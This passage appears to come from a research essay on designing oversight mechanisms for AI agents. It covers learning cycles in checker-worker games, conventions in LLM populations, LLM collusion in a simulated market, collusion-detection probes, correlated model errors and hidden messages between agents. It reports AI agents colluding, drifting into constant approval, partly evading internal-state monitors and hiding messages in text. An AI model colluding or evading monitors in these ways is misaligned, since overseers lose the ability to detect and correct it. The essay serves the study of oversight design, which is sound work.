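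The result is a slight variant of Maskin monotonicity. If the designer stops wanting an outcome when the state changes, some player must strictly prefer it to an alternative in the old state but not in the new one. The panel of three code reviewers meets this condition. But Cabrales and Serrano's mechanism also requires that the intended outcome is never anyone's worst, so that every player has something to lose. The panel fails this requirement because in each state the intended outcome is one reviewer's worst. The designer could fix this by adding fines, which would give every reviewer a worse outcome to avoid. A fine for dissenters also improved results in the laboratory test of Maskin's mechanism.

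Another approach is to choose rewards that make learning predictable. A game is supermodular if, when one player raises its action, the others gain more from raising theirs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that many kinds of learning in such games end up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. Laurent Mathevet's *Supermodular Mechanism Design* (2010) shows how a designer can often adjust payments to make a mechanism supermodular. It also gives conditions under which the designer can narrow the range to a single equilibrium.

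The worked example with two biased agents is supermodular, because a penalty for disagreement gives each agent a reason to reserve more computing capacity when the other does. It has only one equilibrium, so many learning processes will find it. The graders' agreement game is also supermodular if we rank approval above rejection. But its lowest equilibrium is "always reject" and its highest is "always approve", so the theorem allows learning to end anywhere between them.

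### Opposed learners can go in circles

All the equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, which protects debate from the graders' problem. But two opposed learners may never settle on one. Suppose a worker hides a flaw in one of two files, and a checker has time to read only one. In the only equilibrium, each picks a file at random with equal probability. If the worker starts to favour file A, the checker learns to read A more often. The worker then moves to B, the checker follows, and the cycle repeats.

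The swings can even grow. Suppose the worker initially uses A 60% of the time and the checker reads each file equally often. At each update, both change their probability of choosing A by a tenth of the other's distance from 50%. The worker shifts away from the file the checker reads more often, and the checker shifts towards the file the worker uses more often. After 100 simultaneous updates, the swings have grown from 10 percentage points to about 16. If they update in turn instead, the swings neither grow much nor die out. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras (2018) proved that players using any of a broad family of learning rules in continuous time keep returning close to where they started, in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every option some chance.

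This is a problem when the designer stops training and deploys the checker. If the checker was reading A 66% of the time when training stopped, a worker that always uses B will escape detection 66% of the time instead of 50%.

Under many standard learning rules, however, the players' average behaviour over the whole of training approaches an equilibrium. The designer could therefore save many versions of the checker and choose one at random for each job. She could also let the worker learn much faster than the checker. The worker would then immediately exploit any imbalance in the checker's reading, which would push the checker towards an even split. Hammond and Adam-Day's method for training a verifier similarly relies on a fast-learning prover.

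### Conventions among language models

These results concern idealised learners. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

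The experimenters used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models with about 70 billion parameters each. With every model, the group settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached a consensus. The models' weights stayed fixed during the game, so the agents learned only from their recent history.

The letters carried equal rewards, but groups still favoured some over others, even when individual agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, showing no reliable preference. By the third interaction, M's share had risen to 56.3% because the agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These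 differences accumulated until most groups settled on M. A designer who tests a grader only on its own could miss this kind of tendency.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group held to its convention. They started with a full consensus and added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group had started with. If agents simply chose whichever letter was more common, the share would be about half. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it with no committed agents at all.

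Payoffs alone are therefore a poor predictor of how many faulty graders it would take to move a panel of language models to constant approval. Neither letter in the game was ever the right answer, whereas a grader's verdict can be right or wrong. A grader that can see a flaw might hold out longer against its partners, or it might still go along with them because agreement is rewarded.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models, when asked about the game, described it as having only two players and recommended repeating any choice that had worked. If agents had rigidly followed that advice, different pairs would have settled on different letters and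 the group would never have agreed. Memorisation also wouldn't explain why a committed minority could overturn a consensus, and I find the reply persuasive on that result. The dispute matters less for oversight than for social science, because a panel of graders that all approve everything is useless whether the behaviour came from their interactions or from their training data.

### Adding mechanisms to two-player games

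In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested games in which it matters which outcome the players reach, unlike the naming game, where any convention was as good as another. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on one of six two-player games in which each player has two choices, and had 15 models play against copies of themselves. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time.

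The Stag Hunt scenarios resemble the two agents who build one program together. Both players do best if both risk cooperating, but a player who doubts the other is safer not cooperating. Both cooperating and both playing safe are equilibria. On average, the models reached the cooperative equilibrium 57% of the time, with rates from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. Different models playing together scored about 6 points lower on average than copies of the same model.

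The models' choices depended on how a game was presented as well as on its payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 47% of the time when they read a realistic scenario, but defected about 91% of the time when they saw only the payoffs. In games where the players only had to make the same choice, shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points, because some models had been coordinating by picking the first option listed. Graders with the same habit could agree on a verdict without reading the answer.

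Cobben and colleagues then tested six of the models again, each time describing one of five mechanisms in the prompt. The mechanisms were messages before play, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments and a mediator that privately recommends an action to each player. Without a mechanism, these models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by only 3.

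In the Stag Hunt, players need to settle on one of several equilibria, and a mediator can help them choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the mediator recommends, so a mediator can increase cooperation only if the models are willing to follow its advice. Training on the game's rewards could remove that willingness.

In Chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is a crash when neither does. Contracts and messages both backfired, raising crashes from 6% of games to 38% and 26% respectively. Models often went straight when the prompt said that the other side would swerve. A promise to cooperate therefore helps only if the other player's best reply is to cooperate too.

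These tests measure how models react to reading about a mechanism. The models played each game once, with no chance to learn whether the mediator's advice was good or whether anyone would collect the penalties.

### Collusion under public rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested penalties by imposing them on models during repeated play. Two firms run by language models sold the same two goods. Each round, they chose how much of each good to produce, and higher total output lowered the price. The firms couldn't send messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes on their plans. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm producing mostly one good.

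The experimenters compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each. In one, the firms simply maximised profit. In another, the prompt also forbade collusion. In the third, a program checked public market data for signs of collusion and applied published penalties. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could end in temporary suspension.

| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average level, from 0 to 4 |
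|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Published and enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

These levels are relative to the market's Nash equilibrium. A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm specialises over 150% more than it would in equilibrium.

The ban in the prompt made little difference overall, and the average level for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced penalties lowered the average level for all six combinations of models. This is good evidence that enforced penalties work better than a ban in the prompt, at least in this market.

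However, the penalties didn't lead to an equilibrium in which nobody breaks the rules. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or other penalty. The program also looked for market concentration and specialisation, the same quantities that define the levels in the table, so part of the improvement could come from firms learning to avoid those signs while still limiting competition. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that the firms competed more, but the fines may account for some of the fall.

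Using models from different companies didn't help prevent collusion in this experiment. Without penalties, the average level was 2.80 to 3.20 for firms that used the same model and 2.93 to 3.60 for firms that used different ones. Firms can divide a market even when they use different models, because each can see what the other produces and respond.

### What collusion detectors respond to

Penalties deter collusion only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. An oversight designer rarely has data as informative as market shares, so some researchers look for signs of collusion inside the models. They train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In tests by Rose and colleagues (2026) on the NARCBench benchmark, probes distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

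Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the experimenters in these tests told every colluding agent to collude and no honest agent to do so. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction, without detecting whether the agent had decided to follow it.

To separate the two, they simulated committees that discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. Some agents were secretly instructed to push the group towards the wrong option. Others received the same instruction with a note saying they had declined it, and these agents refused to take part. Most of the agents were copies of Qwen3-14B. The table gives each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen refuser. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

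| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained by the published method | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusers as examples of honest agents | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the agents' context | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents' free choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The published method couldn't tell colluders from refusers. Including refusers in the training data seemed to solve the problem, but the probe was mostly detecting the instruction and the note about declining. When Mohsin and Rahman removed those and ran the same messages through the model again, most of the advantage disappeared. The score dropped less in code review and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. They also rebuilt a second published detector, AcMAS, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

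NARCBench also scored groups after the vote. A rule that only checks for votes for the wrong option achieves an AUROC of 0.99 at that stage, but it finds nothing before the vote.

Some trace of the decision does remain. The last probe in the table was trained on agents that had all read the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to join. With more honest examples in its training data, it caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote and flagged 1% of honest groups. If one group in 1,000 colluded, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

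Even a detector this weak could deter collusion. In the data-centre example, the monitor and the actor together gain about 0.119 points from their side agreement. With those detection rates, a fine of about 0.27 points for each alarm would outweigh that gain, while an honest pair would lose less than 0.003 points per job. This assumes the designer can collect the fine and that the rates hold for the collusion she faces.

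The second assumption is doubtful when nobody has told the agents to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tested their instruction-trained probe on published examples of collusion that emerged by itself, and it did no better than guessing. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans openly. If a detector flags honest and colluding pairs equally often, no fine is large enough to deter collusion.

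The probes did better when the researchers trained a collusive goal into the model's weights rather than putting it in the prompt. One probe ranked these agents above honest ones with an AUROC of over 0.99. But at the threshold set earlier, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups, so a designer would have to recalibrate it for each new setting. Agents could also partly evade such probes. When the researchers told colluders in the prompt that a monitor was reading their internal states and instructed them to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%.

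The earlier near-perfect results are therefore evidence that probes can detect an instruction to collude, which is useful if an attacker has inserted one into an agent's input. They give little reason to expect that a probe would detect graders drifting into constant approval, because those graders have received no such instruction and may never have decided to collude.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

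Many oversight designs assume that components make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, which has more options per question, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random.

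Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, after allowing for accuracy and other differences. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard. So most of the agreement remains when a designer buys models from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

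More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, the fitted formula gives about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A designer who switches to more accurate graders may therefore see fewer mistakes, but a second grader may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Suppose two graders each answer four-option questions correctly 80% of the time, and whether one is wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is. If they chose wrong answers at random, about 2.0% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, which is the measured rate, the share would be about 3.6%. The real figure could be higher still if models also tend to fail on the same questions, which this measure leaves out.

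Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against those of another model, the judge. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

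### Keeping agents separate

Some designs need components to be separate as well as different. The guarantee for two provers in neural interactive proofs, for example, holds only if they can't communicate during questioning. Blocking direct messages may not be enough, because agents can also respond to one another's actions. The firms in the market experiment couldn't send messages, yet half of the runs without penalties ended in severe collusion. Language models can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, as Mohsin and Rahman note, so any text that passes between two agents could carry a hidden message.

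A designer who relies on separation therefore has to look for every place where one agent could leave something for another to read, and keep checking while the agents run. She should also work out what her scheme still guarantees if the agents can communicate.
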